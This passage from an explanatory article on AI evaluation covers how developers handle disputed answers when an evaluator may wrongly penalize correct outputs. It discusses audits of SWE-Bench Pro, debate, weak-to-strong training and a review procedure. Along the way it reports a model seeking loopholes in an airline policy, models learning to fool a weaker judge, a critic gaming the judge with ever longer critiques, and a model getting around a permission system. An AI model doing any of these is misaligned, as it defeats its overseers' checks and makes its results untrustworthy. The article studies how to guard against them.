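If none of these tests applies, someone has to judge, and they should form an opinion before hearing anyone else's. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a useful model, although it judged tasks rather than individual answers. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinions from the task description, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They had to give concrete evidence, and they passed on disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

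"Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. But when the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in only 74% of cases. So the engineers and agents mostly agreed that a task was broken but often disagreed about why, and a developer needs to know why to fix it.

The procedure has two weaknesses. The engineers saw only flagged tasks and could have guessed that something was wrong with each one. Mixing in unflagged tasks would have shown how often they call a sound task broken, and might have revealed faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed. They also saw the reference solution before giving a verdict, which could make a different solution look wrong. It would be safer for reviewers to judge a disputed answer before they see the reference answer or learn that a model wrote the disputed one.

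In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists marked where the reasoning went wrong, and two language models did the same by arguing with each other. When the study settled differences between the two sets of labels, it hid which came from people and which from the models, so that neither source would be favored for its reputation.

Experts can follow all these precautions and still disagree. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), three experts judged which of 400 images had wrong labels. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before they rely on such judgments. When agreement is this low, a majority vote among three reviewers is a weak basis for a penalty. If reviewers also predict how their colleagues will vote, the developer can apply the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, but recording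 the case as unresolved may be more honest.

### Asking again with a clearer instruction

When the dispute is about what an instruction was meant to achieve, the developer can state the intent and run the case again. Anthropic did this with the airline policy, and the model stopped looking for loopholes. Running the test takes little effort, but deciding what the intent was is harder and may mean asking the people who wrote the instruction.

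If the behavior stops when the instruction explicitly forbids it, the model was probably working within the original instruction, and the developer can correct the wording without penalizing anything. If it continues, the model is not following a clear instruction, and a penalty is justified. Testing a version that explicitly permits the behavior would also help show whether the model can do it well when it is wanted.

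A clearer instruction can't show what the original one meant, and it doesn't show that the model will respect the purpose of the next unclear rule. If a model looks for a gap in every policy and stops only when someone closes it, the developer may reasonably want to train away that general habit, even if each instance was within the rules.

### Debate when the judge can't check the work

All of these tests assume that someone can recognize the right answer, given enough time. For work beyond the evaluator's ability, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't solve the problem can still follow an argument about one point. When an answer is surprising but correct, a debater can explain to the judge why it isn't a mistake. For example, a judge who thinks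 1900 was a leap year only needs to hear about the century rule and look it up.

Debate is usually compared with **consultancy**, in which one AI system or expert argues for a single answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), non-expert judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though part of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting information that the judges lacked. With more skilled debaters, judges did better in debates and worse in consultancy, which suggests that persuasive experts are most dangerous when no one argues against them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate between AI systems on claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy.

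The newest results with human judges are positive but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The final accuracy isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, although the starting point was deliberately poor. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

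Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debates. When the judges on a panel were similar, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the right one, even though the correct minority had been more confident. The effect reversed in diverse panels. Developers who use panels should therefore choose diverse reviewers and record each person's verdict before any discussion.

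For AI judges, the quality of the critic seems to matter most. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, so one independent critique may be enough.

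Debate helped judges less with correct answers than with wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, but they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Opus 4.5, which started as too strict a judge, may be an exception. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting fewer wrong solutions the better kind of improvement, because a false rejection only withholds reward. But under GRPO, a false rejection usually also makes the correct answer less likely.

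Training the critic can create false rejections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both roles on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was correct. In early experiments, the critiques grew steadily longer, and the judge mistook length for substance and rejected almost every solution, which must have included many correct ones.

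Limiting critiques to 150 words corrected the imbalance. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined as the model learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point.

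### Learning from a weaker supervisor

**Weak-to-strong training** accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to keep the stronger model from copying them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

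(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, its student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the supervisor's student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the share is 0.5. A share of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has a lot of relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. When GPT-4 was also rewarded for confidence in its own predictions, which let it keep them when they conflicted with the labels, the share rose to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward models, which matter most for RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may predict human judgment so well that they could easily imitate people's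 mistakes.

Later work found several ways this can fail. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often did worse than its supervisors when the data differed from the supervisors' training data. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns which to trust. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that common techniques don't reliably lead to the right answer when the supervisor is biased.

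*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that training should take into account whether the strong model can already answer the question. One way to do this comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on the problem. One of the agents' methods estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on each kind of example and combines that with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the supervisor chooses answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives odds of 9 to 1 for B. The combined odds for B are 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the student is trained on B. But the same calculation would also replace a correct label from the supervisor if the strong model gave high enough odds to the wrong answer.

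Their best method recovered 97% of the gap on a test of chat preferences, compared with the 23% that two of the researchers recovered after a week of tuning older methods. Both models were small, at half a billion and 4 billion parameters. When the team tried the method from the example on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. The result is promising, but nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale where developers need it.

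Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the supervisor was unsure and the student was confidently wrong. Such mistakes made up a larger share of the student's errors when its confidence scores varied widely, and the researchers suggest using that variation as an early warning. This warning can help a developer decide where to look, but it can't show whether the student is right in a particular case.

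### A procedure for disputed answers

A developer who suspects that training is about to penalize something correct could proceed as follows.

1. **Hold the penalty.** Leave the answer out of the update, which is different from giving it a reward of zero. In the earlier example of eight answers with one false rejection, the rejected answer got an advantage of −1.29. If the developer removes it, training neither encourages nor discourages it, and the other seven get +0.63 if accepted and −1.58 if wrong. Training can continue in the meantime. One of the Anthropic agents' best methods did something similar, sharply reducing the weight of examples on which the supervisor and another signal disagreed.

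2. **Reproduce the behavior.** Run the same case again, then change the details. A model that can really find the area of a triangle will do it with other side lengths, while a lucky guess won't carry over. Rare behavior takes patience: if it appears once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

3. **Test it.** Decide whether the dispute is about the result, the intent or the method, and use the cheapest test that can settle it. Reviewers should write down beforehand what would convince them that the behavior is a fault.

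4. **Correct the evaluator if it was wrong.** Fix the whole class of mistakes and regrade earlier rejections of the same kind. Then submit some deliberately wrong answers, to make sure that the corrected evaluator hasn't become too lenient. The CORE-Bench team points out that changing the grading makes scores hard to compare over time, so the developer should keep the old version and rerun older models on the new one.

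5. **Recheck abilities after training.** Sample the behavior before and after, because average accuracy can rise while it disappears. If a model used an unusual method in 5% of its answers before training, 64 answers without it afterwards would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the method has gone, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with the corrected evaluator.

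### The cost of waiting and the cost of leniency

Developers cannot investigate every disagreement, but a rough calculation helps to show which ones are worth reviewing. Suppose that penalizing a correct answer does 1 unit of harm, and that excusing a real error does 4, since training then leaves the error in place and users may act on it. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers always reach the right verdict.

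| Model's accuracy | Always penalize | Always excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | 3.72 |
| 97% | 0.62 | 1.53 |

*Average cost per disagreement with a key that is 5% wrong.*

Penalizing is the better default in both rows, even though the 97% model is right in most of its disputes. But reviewing one of that model's disputes is worth up to 0.62 units, about nine times as much as reviewing one of the weaker model's. Developers of weak models can mostly trust the key and check a small sample, while developers of strong ones should expect to spend much more on review.

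Delay is also more harmful for some behaviors than for others. Developers can spend weeks checking an odd proof without hurting anyone. If a model finds an unexpected way around a permission system, the developer should block it in the product immediately, but can do so without penalizing it in training. Penalizing it risks erasing an ability before anyone understands it.

The larger danger is that evaluators will use "it might be brilliant" to excuse errors. At 60% accuracy, 93% of the answers that contradict the key are wrong, and strangeness doesn't make them any better. If evaluators withhold penalties from strange-looking answers and penalize only ordinary mistakes, the model may also learn to make more strange mistakes. To prevent this, developers could set a deadline for each withheld penalty, after which the ordinary verdict applies unless someone has found evidence against it.
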